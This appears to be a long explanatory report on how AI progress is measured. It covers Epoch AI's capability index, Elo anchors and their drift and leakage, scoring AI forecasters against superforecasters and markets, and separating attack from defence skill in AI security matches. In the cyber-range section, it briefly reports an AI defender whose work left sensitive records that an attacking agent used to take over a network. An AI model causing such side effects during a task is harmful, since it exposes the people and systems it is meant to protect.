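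Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. A program estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores and not the models' release dates or the computing power that went into them. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores close to 0 or 100% give little information about its ability.

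As with Elo, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, but any error in the estimated gap between the two models affects every other model's score. For example, if the true gap were 10% smaller than estimated, a model with a score of 174 should have about 177.

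In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. This put the frontier 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, when the index launched.

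Epoch AI gives slopes for two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, the puzzle test ARC-AGI (0.21) and the programming test WeirdML (0.08). The formula then predicts these scores:

| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4% | 23% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates GPT-5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet very well, but it hardly distinguishes a model at 160 on the common scale from one at 174. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score near zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate those two. The estimated distance from 130 to 174 therefore depends on a series of overlapping benchmarks and on intermediate models that scored in the middle of each.

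An unchanged model's ECI can shift slightly because each new result affects the whole fit. Epoch AI also reserves the right to change the two calibration points. Anyone comparing models across years should therefore take all the scores from the same release of the index.

The index is closer to an absolute measure than an Arena rating because benchmark questions normally stay the same. But developers can train for particular benchmarks, and they may publish only flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The index also reduces capability to one number, so a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. This matters for dangerous capabilities, which may be specialised. The index excludes benchmarks scored by Elo because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

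### When an anchor wears out

An *anchor* is a frozen reference that evaluators use to link results from different dates. It becomes less precise when newer systems beat it almost every time. Suppose a model wins 396 of 400 games against a frozen opponent and loses the other 4. Its 99% score corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 635 to 1,025. Two fewer losses would have raised the estimate by 120 points. With no losses, the results would show only that the lead is at least about 810 points.

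For n games with an expected score of p, the standard error of the measured gap in Elo points is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The product p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, is largest at 50% and falls almost to zero near 100%. A game with an expected score of 76% is worth about 73% as much as an even one. At 91% it is worth a third as much, and at 99% only 4%.

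Evaluators can instead measure a large gap in steps. If the new model plays an intermediate one, and that model plays the old anchor, the two gaps add up to the total. Each step is easier to measure, but the steps' errors also combine. If they are independent, their squares add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_k^2}$$

The table shows the 95% margins for an 800-point gap, divided into equal links.

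| Links | Gap per link | Margin per link, 400 games each | Total margin, 400 games per link | Total margin, 400 games in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | ±172 | ±172 | ±172 |
| 2 | 400 | ±59 | ±84 | ±118 |
| 4 | 200 | ±40 | ±80 | ±159 |
| 8 | 100 | ±35 | ±100 | ±284 |

One intermediate opponent cuts the total margin by about a third without extra games. Four links do slightly better than two when every link gets 400 games, but they require twice as many games. If the total number of games is fixed, eight links are much worse than none. So a chain should have only as many links as it needs to keep each match informative. Links of about 400 points make the best use of the games, although shorter ones give some protection if a model turns out stronger or weaker than expected.

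These margins account only for chance. A bias that repeats in every link grows in proportion to the number of links, while random errors partly cancel. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) describes how AlphaGo's developers accepted a new version during training only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the previous best. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, with a margin of ±34. Lucky versions were more likely to pass, so adding up the measured leads of successive versions would overstate the progress. If each of 20 steps came out 5 points too high, the total would be 100 points too high. Measuring each link again with new games after choosing the version would correct this.

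In self-play, a model can inflate its rating by learning to exploit the previous version, and this inflation adds up when ratings are chained across versions. Playing the newest model directly against the oldest is a useful check, even if the newest wins 99% of the games. If the rating gaps between successive versions add up to 800 points but the newest model loses 20 of 400 games to the oldest, the direct estimate is only about 510 points, and the chained estimate is probably wrong.

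### Choosing and replacing anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how an anchor's strength affects the ranking it produces. AI judges compared every pair of answers from 22 language models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version of ArenaHard. The study then measured how well comparisons with a single anchor reproduced the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was the mid-level Gemma 3 27B, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.82. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so its results on those prompts could not show how the others compared.

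By their calculation, distinguishing two models takes 617 prompts on which they differ if one model wins 55% of those prompts. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons were informative, so the test would need 1,372 prompts in total. Even with the most informative anchor, it would need about 1,000, more than the benchmark contains.

A model in the middle of today's field will be near the bottom in a year or two, so evaluators who track progress need anchor models at several levels. Three is a sensible minimum, because with only two, nobody could tell which one had changed if the gap between their scores shifted. Five or six, roughly 200 points apart and from different developers, would let evaluators drop one and still keep the scale.

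A good time to add a stronger anchor is when the best systems score about 90% against the strongest existing one. At 95%, each game gives less than a fifth as much information about the difference in strength as a game between equal opponents. The old anchor can stay in the pool to measure weaker systems and to check the chain of anchors that links results from different dates.

Old and new anchors should overlap until the error in the link between them is small compared with the changes that matter. Measuring a 200-point gap to within 25 points either way takes about 1,000 games. Both sets of anchors should also face the same opponents on the same prompts in at least two rounds of testing. If the gap between them changes from one round to the next by more than chance would explain, the link is unstable, and the evaluators will know this before they depend on it.

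For benchmarks, overlap means running many mid-level models on both the old test and its replacement, because models that score 2% or 98% on either test add little information about how the two scores relate.

An anchor can leak when developers train on a benchmark's published answers or on an opponent's outputs. Evaluators can detect this by looking for a system that does much better against one anchor than its other results predict. If the other anchors imply a score of 76% and the system gets 90%, it has an unexplained advantage of about 180 Elo points. Similarly, a model that should get 40% on a set of old questions but gets 75% has probably seen them if it scores as predicted on newly written questions of the same kind. Evaluators can only run this check if they have kept some opponents or questions private.

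A model that runs on its developer's servers can change without a new name. In 2023 LMSYS had to separate two versions of GPT-4 after an automatic update, and they scored 49 points apart (1201 and 1152). In July 2026 Arena restarted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. In August it replaced an image model's scores, which had been collected through another company's service, with scores from the developer's own service.

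An anchor has probably changed if every opponent suddenly does better against it, but if only a few new systems do, they have more likely trained on it. Evaluators can also send the anchor a fixed set of prompts each month and compare its answers with saved earlier ones, allowing for normal variation between runs. A changed anchor should enter the pool as a new model, with no rating carried over.

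The safest anchor is an open-weight model whose files the evaluators keep, along with the exact settings and software they used to run it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers to keep a listed model available for only 30 days after launch, which is far too short for comparisons across years. If the strongest models are available only as hosted services, evaluators can save those models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Even after a service has closed, a later model can answer the same prompts, and the same judges can compare its answers with the saved ones.

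## Scoring AI forecasters when rivals and questions change

Forecasting questions, unlike essay prompts, can't be reused once their outcomes are known, so each new test of AI forecasters needs new questions. It usually has new competitors as well. A forecaster's score can therefore rise because it got better, because its rivals were weaker or because the new questions were easier.

### Four ways to score a forecast

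The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome:

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds note in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe.

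The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score lower. This score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score hardly changes, but the logarithmic score drops to −6.9.

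Both scores depend only on the forecast and the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus ranks AI systems with scores that also depend on their rivals. Its *head-to-head score* for A against B is

$$H = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that A and B gave to the actual outcome. This is 100 times the difference between their logarithmic scores. The *peer score* extends the comparison to everyone who answered the question, and amounts to a forecaster's average head-to-head score against the others. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so their average can't rise even if every participant becomes more accurate.

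Suppose that A and B both improve between two seasons, and that these are their forecasts for a typical event that happens:

| | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of A and B | 60% and 40% | 90% and 60% |
| Brier scores of A and B | 0.16 and 0.36 | 0.01 and 0.16 |
| Logarithmic scores of A and B | −0.51 and −0.92 | −0.11 and −0.51 |
| A's head-to-head score against B | +40.5 | +40.5 |

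Both forecasters improved on the Brier and logarithmic scores, but the head-to-head score did not change. If B alone had improved, A's head-to-head score would have fallen to zero.

### Why absolute accuracy moves with the questions

If an event has a true probability of p and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is

$$E[b] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the last term. A forecaster who correctly gives each event a 70% chance will score 0.21 on average, while one who gives 80% to events that have a 90% chance will score 0.10. The second forecaster is less accurate but gets the better score because the questions were easier.

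Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the company Good Judgment sells their forecasts. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that their forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Both figures assumed that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters were ahead either way, but that one race could change their score by 0.022, which is more than their reported lead of 0.015.

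*An IRT forecasting model* makes the same criticism of average Brier scores and proposes estimating forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty together, as item response theory does for exam questions. Metaculus uses the simpler remedy of giving everyone the same questions and comparing forecasters with each other. But this makes scores depend on rivals again. It also doesn't completely remove the effect of difficulty, because two forecasters who are both nearly certain, and right, will have a head-to-head score close to zero however much they differ in skill.

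### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus has compared AI forecasting systems, or bots, with its professional forecasters since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the fifth comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. If the team had been chosen by results on the 99 shared questions, its score on them would have overstated its skill, because some bots would have been chosen partly for luck.

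For a yes/no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. They answered in the last hour and a half, so they may have had slightly fresher news.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
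| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the summer figure. The interval for that figure is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. For example, if the professionals gave it 80%, the bots gave it about 65%. At a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it about 79%.

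### What the dip can mean

The bot team's score fell by 11 points between late 2024 and mid-2025, although AI models were improving quickly. In its mid-2025 report, Metaculus found "no clear trend", and Wilson later noted that the true score could have been −15 all along. A constant score of about −15 fits the intervals for all four seasons, and chance alone would scatter the results at least this widely about 30% of the time.

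The questions changed too. Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions in early 2025 and adapted its own bots' prompt to handle both these and numeric questions, which suggests that the 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −14.8 on yes/no questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. On yes/no questions alone, the team's score therefore fell about 6 points from late 2024, roughly half the published drop.

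The professionals may also have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. If professionals use the same models that power the bots, a new model can help both teams and leave the gap between them unchanged.

The improvement of nearly 19 points from mid-2025 to spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The change in the mix of question types accounts for only about one of those points, since applying the mid-2025 scores for each type to the spring mix gives −18.7.

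The questions within each type may also have become easier, which is harder to rule out. The interval narrowed from about ±9 to ±4 with almost the same number of questions, because the spread of the bots' scores across questions fell from about 42 points to 18. The spread could have fallen because the bots made fewer large mistakes, or because the outcomes were more predictable and left less room for disagreement. The number of bots had also grown from 96 to 173, which gave the organisers more candidates for the team of ten.

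In spring 2026 the teams' average scores were nearly level, but the professionals' forecasts were closer to the truth on 64% of the questions. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, and the questions were independent, a split that uneven would come up less than 1% of the time.

Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring 2026. By summer only four did, according to Wilson, although the team score had hardly moved. The drop is suggestive, but a few lucky or unlucky forecasts can change the ranking of forecasters who are close in skill.

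### Using old bots as frozen references

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which could help separate these explanations. Each bot searches the news, runs a simple prompt five times and combines the answers. Metaculus has kept the prompt nearly the same since 2024 while adding new models.

The best in-house bot placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four seasons. The best bot with the standard design placed 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, both just outside the top 10%. Most of the decline in rank therefore happened between mid-2025, when the best in-house bot placed 2nd of 96, and autumn 2025.

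The bots in this series used nearly the same method but different models. The one that came 4th in 2024 used GPT-4o, and the one that came 18th in 2026 used GPT-5.1. The fall in rank shows that outside developers learned to get more from frontier models than a simple prompt does. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in autumn 2025 the top five bots beat a simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question.

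The in-house bot that used OpenAI's o3 is closer to a frozen reference. It came 2nd in mid-2025 and was outside the top 20 by spring 2026. Its model had not changed, so either the field had improved or the bot had become worse at forecasting current events.

A frozen bot can get worse as its training data becomes outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Access to recent articles reduced but did not eliminate the loss. Outdated training data probably wasn't the main reason for o3's fall, because o3 still came 4th among 65 in-house bots in spring 2026, about 3 points behind the leader, and their intervals overlapped.

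Freezing a bot means keeping its settings fixed as well as its model. The GPT-5.1 bot scored 11.3 against the other in-house bots with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, so switching from standard to high would look like substantial progress even with the same model.

Because head-to-head scores are differences between logarithmic scores, they add up exactly when everyone answers the same questions:

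$$H(\text{bots, pros}) = H(\text{bots, frozen}) - H(\text{pros, frozen})$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how a frozen bot helps to explain a change in the gap.

| Situation | Bots against frozen bot | Professionals against frozen bot | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First season | +15 | +35 | −20 |
| Later: only the bots improved | +34 | +35 | −1 |
| Later: only the professionals got worse | +15 | +16 | −1 |
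| Later: the questions became very easy | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Later: only the frozen bot aged | +25 | +45 | −20 |
| Later: bots and professionals both improved | +25 | +45 | −20 |

The last two rows are identical, so distinguishing the cases they describe requires several frozen bots whose training data end at different dates. If the oldest bot's scores steadily fall relative to those of the newer ones, some of the apparent progress comes from the frozen bots' information going out of date.

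Metaculus already runs something similar. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that gives major models one fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions and sets GPT-4o's score to zero. In May 2026 the best model was about 16 points behind the professionals, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. These models ran without elaborate tools, so the result is compatible with the near-tie between the two teams.

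### How ForecastBench compares people and models that answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach with its benchmark, ForecastBench. Every two weeks, the institute asks 500 yes/no questions. Half are *market questions*, which come from prediction platforms, and half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as economic statistics and stock prices.

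Superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and the latest models share no questions with them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how the benchmark compares the two groups anyway. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, d, from the forecaster's Brier score and averages the result over the n questions answered:

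$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b_i - d_i)$$

For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. If the market gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, the question's difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, and subtracting the difficulty gives an adjusted score of −0.05, which is better than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's accuracy and each question's difficulty together.

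The adjustment seems to work much better than leaving scores unadjusted. In the institute's simulations of forecasters who answer different questions, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

But on market questions, the reference is a rival that can improve. If a forecaster keeps scoring 0.08 on the same kind of question while the market improves from 0.10 to 0.09, the forecaster's adjusted score worsens from −0.02 to −0.01. This is a realistic concern because AI systems may now help set the prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts meeting founders who said their systems made large profits on prediction markets. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the adjustment favours the superforecasters, because they were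 compared with less accurate markets.

### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Tests of the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time a named system had done so.

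A large p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a comparison with too few questions would also produce one. The institute described the results only as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warned that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, whose business depends on the superforecasters' reputation, objected in *Not So Fast* mainly that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. It also objected that the superforecasters had hardly updated their forecasts and had worked mostly alone, though research has found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect and can prepare for them.

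Because the human forecasts are old, they are a poor guide to whether AI beats the best human forecasters today. Their age matters less for tracking AI progress, which requires a fixed human result for comparison. The weak point in tracking progress is the link between the 2024 questions and the later ones.

The complaint about working conditions is fair, but it applies much less to Metaculus. Its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and could discuss them. The two groups also scored nearly the same there in 2026, which makes the institute's conclusion more believable. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but there is no such margin in the two seasons published since then.

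The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published results by early December.

### How unchanged forecasts lost 4.7 points

In April 2026, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions. By August it had fallen to 75.6, though nobody had changed a single forecast from 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the way ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into its *Brier Index*:

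$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{a + C}\right)$$

The constant C is the average difficulty of the market questions in the pool. The adjusted score can be negative, and adding C makes it resemble an ordinary Brier score again. Taking the square root and reversing the scale then gives a score where 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50.

The superforecasters' adjusted score is based on 57 resolved market questions. Their Brier score on these questions was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, a difference of −0.0173.

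| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score, a | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| a + C | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Market index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The constant rose by 37% because the newer questions in the pool were harder for the markets to predict. They may have been harder because questions about the near future resolve first, and longer-term ones join the pool later.

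The institute confirms in its posts that it measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's Brier score and uses the square-root formula. Dominus worked out the constant from the benchmark's code and data files. August's value is well supported because it equals the average of the institute's published difficulties. But Dominus inferred April's value from the published index of 80.3, so the April column shows only that the explanation is consistent.

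Comparisons between forecasters on the same day are still valid. In August, Cassi's system had an index of 76.6, one point above the superforecasters. Comparing it with the superforecasters' April index of 80.3 would have put it almost 4 points behind. If the institute had kept April's constant, the superforecasters would have stayed at 80.3 and Cassi's system would have scored 81.5.

The constant also affects comparisons made on a single day. In April, Good Judgment converted the indexes of 80.3 and 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, which include C, and concluded that the best AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's constant, the same two adjusted scores become 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error is 33% larger. The difference in adjusted scores is about 0.020 in both cases, so it is the better figure to quote.

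The Forecasting Research Institute originally said the index rewarded honest forecasts, as the Brier score does, but the square root can reward exaggeration instead. For a single question, the index is 100(1 − |f − o|), so someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect 58 points for saying so and 70 points for saying 100%. When a reader raised the issue, the institute acknowledged the error and explained that it did not affect the ranking. The benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the root, which preserves the forecasters' order.

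### What a forecaster earns by copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw such prices too. A forecaster can do quite well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

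The score for copying follows from the same formula. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero and, in August 2026, an index of

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769}\right) = 72.3$$

The older price in the prompt is slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which both prices were known, its Brier score was 0.0076 higher. Adding this gives

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769+0.0076}\right) = 70.9$$

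Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than this baseline. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it. A system with internet access can look up the current market price, so 72.3 is a fairer baseline for it. By that measure, Cassi's system leads the market by 4.3 points.

Dominus also claims that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown. But that test used the adjusted score, which is zero at the due-date price, so it compared forecasters with a price ten days newer than the one in their prompts. The 442 therefore probably include some that did no worse than the price they saw. The same limitation applies to the finding that, after correcting for 527 tests, no forecaster demonstrably beat the market.

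Giving models the market price can hide progress in their own forecasting. In ForecastBench's own runs on the same questions, the models' median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when they had the price and by 0.036 a year when they had neither the price nor outside tools. Most of the year's improvement did not appear on the leaderboard that supplied the price, where GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions even though newer ones had joined.

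Using the market price is legitimate when the goal is the best possible forecast. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price and reconsiders when the two differ widely. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved an earlier version by nearly 0.01 Brier points. That helps customers, but not on questions that have no market. A system's score without access to a price is a better measure of how well it can judge a new situation by itself.

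### How to track forecasting ability across years

About once a year, a new panel of people should answer the same questions as the AI systems, at the same time. One group should work with AI assistance and another without it, since otherwise better AI will raise the human reference too. With the spread that Metaculus saw in spring 2026, a panel needs about 100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point head-to-head gap, and more than 600 for a 2-point gap.

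As with the anchors on a leaderboard, evaluators need to keep at least three frozen bots running, and each should keep the same prompt and search method between rounds. A bot that always submits the current market price is also worth including because it has no training data to go out of date, although the market itself may become more accurate.

**Operators should publish raw and adjusted scores together.** For each group, they should report the average Brier and logarithmic scores, the adjusted score, and the average difficulty of its questions. They should keep any rescaling constant fixed. If it has to change, they should recalculate all past scores and label them with the new version. Publishing every forecast lets others repeat the calculation with a different difficulty estimate.

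Evaluations should report how much a forecaster improves on any price it was given. The simplest measure is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. If the price scores 0.084 and the forecaster scores 0.080, the gain is 0.004. Running the same system without the price, and with its search tools blocked from finding one, shows how accurate it is on its own.

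## Separating attack skill from defence skill in security tests

Evaluators can score a forecaster without looking at its rivals, because events supply the answers. They can't score an attacker without giving it something to attack. If an AI system breaks into 40% of the networks in a test, that figure depends both on the system's skill and on how well someone had secured the networks. In the simplest model, the log-odds of a successful attack are the difference between the two:

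$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d$$

Here p is the attack success rate, a is the attacker's skill and d is the strength of the defence. A success rate of 40% means the defence is ahead by 0.41, whether both sides are poor or both are excellent.

This is the Elo formula with an attacker and a defence in place of two players. Chess players do the same job, but attacking and defending are different skills. A single AI model has some of each and may improve faster at one than the other. The success rate also depends on the rules of the test, such as the time limit, what each side knows at the start and what counts as a successful defence.

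### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security weaknesses and had 15 minutes to protect their own computer and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full administrator access, while the attackers started with only their target's address.

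A team could score up to 300 points for capturing hidden files, called flags, and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. Twelve matches were draws. In nine of those, neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running throughout.

| What the team achieved | Teams | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Patched at least one weakness | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
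| Patched, and kept all services running | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Patched, kept services running and kept the attacker out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

Defence looks much stronger than attack in the first two rows, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.019). However, the defending agents often broke something while fixing something else. When a successful defence also had to keep every service running, the defence success rate fell slightly below the break-in rate, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.81). With only 46 results, the break-in rate could be anywhere from 14 points below the rate in the third row to 22 points above it, so this does not show that attack and defence were evenly matched.

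Patching one weakness also doesn't keep an attacker out if there is another, or if the attacker is already inside. In the match-by-match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 computers whose defenders had patched something, and 5 of the 21 others, so the patching rate is clearly a poor measure of protection. Patching probably didn't make break-ins more likely. The pattern could arise because a computer with obvious weaknesses is easier both to patch and to attack.

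The match scores are an even weaker measure of attack skill. Eleven matches had a winner, and a difference in uptime decided ten of them. In eight of those ten, neither team captured a flag, and in the other two, each team captured one. Only one team won because its attack was better.

With a much better model on both teams, each team would still have an even chance of winning, because the teams would be identical. The break-in rate could change, but it would stay at 28% if a and d rose by the same amount.

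In practice, attackers and defenders may not get equal upgrades. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A match that gives both sides the new model on the same day leaves out this delay.

Hack The Box closed that part of its platform in June 2025, so nobody can now run new agents against the old ones in the original setting. Evaluators who want to make such comparisons need to keep their own copies of the agents and the target computers.

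### Reading both gains from a cross-table

A *cross-table* is a table of results in which every generation of attacker meets every generation of defender. It applies the idea of testing against past opponents to both sides at once. This invented example shows the success rate of the attack in each pairing, with the log-odds in brackets:

| | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Old attacker** | 40% (−0.41) | 15% (−1.73) |
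| **New attacker** | 75% (+1.10) | 40% (−0.41) |

An evaluator who only ran matches between contemporaries would see 40% in both years. The other two cells show that both sides improved a lot:

- Against the old defence, the new attacker's log-odds are 1.50 higher than the old attacker's. Its odds of success rose from 2 to 3 against it to 3 to 1 in its favour, a factor of 4.5.
- Against the old attacker, the new defence lowers the log-odds by 1.33, which cuts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 3.8.

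Three cells are enough to calculate these gains, which leaves the fourth to test whether they simply add. If they do, the log-odds for the new attacker against the new defence should be −0.41 + 1.50 − 1.33 = −0.23, which is a success rate of 44%. The actual rate is 40%, so the simple model is nearly right. (Adding and subtracting percentage points would have predicted 50%, which is one reason to use log-odds.)

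The gains come out slightly differently if we measure them against the new opponents. The attacker's gain is then 1.33 and the defence's is 1.50. A fair summary averages the two comparisons. Writing L for the log-odds, with the attacker's generation first and the defence's second,

$$\text{attack gain} = \tfrac12\big[(L_{\text{new,old}}-L_{\text{old,old}})+(L_{\text{new,new}}-L_{\text{old,new}})\big]$$

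$$\text{defence gain} = \tfrac12\big[(L_{\text{old,old}}-L_{\text{old,new}})+(L_{\text{new,old}}-L_{\text{new,new}})\big]$$

Both averages are 1.42, or about 246 Elo points. They are equal because subtracting the second formula from the first leaves only L(new,new) − L(old,old), which is zero here. Matches between contemporaries therefore measure only the difference between the two gains, and would give the same result if both sides had gained 5, or nothing.

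### When the gains don't add

Suppose the new attacker had beaten the new defence 70% of the time instead of 40%. The simple model predicts 44%, so it would not explain this result. The attacker's gain would be 1.50 against the old defence but 2.58 against the new one, and the new defence would hardly be better than the old one at stopping the new attacker. The most likely reason would be that the new defence introduced a weakness that only the new attacker can exploit.

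An AI defender's work can help the attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI defender whose work left sensitive information in the network's monitoring records. The attacker found the records and used them to take over the network. Without the defender, it would have had to find another way to do so.

The fourth cell can also come out lower than the simple model predicts. If the developers of the new defence had trained it against the new attacker, the success rate might be 20%. Nearly all of the attacker's gain would then disappear against that defence, but it would remain against others. In either case, evaluators should publish all four cells, because no single number describes how much the attacker improved. Testing a third generation on each side helps to locate the problem, because the simple model then fits nine cells with five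 numbers, which leaves four checks instead of one.

### How many attempts, and with what budget

The standard error of the log-odds in one cell is about 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n independent attempts. For the success rates in the example, this gives the following 95% margins:

| Attempts per cell | Margin on each average gain | Margin on the test of whether gains add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.4 | ±2.9 |
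| 100 | ±0.45 | ±0.91 |
| 400 | ±0.23 | ±0.45 |
| 1,600 | ±0.11 | ±0.23 |

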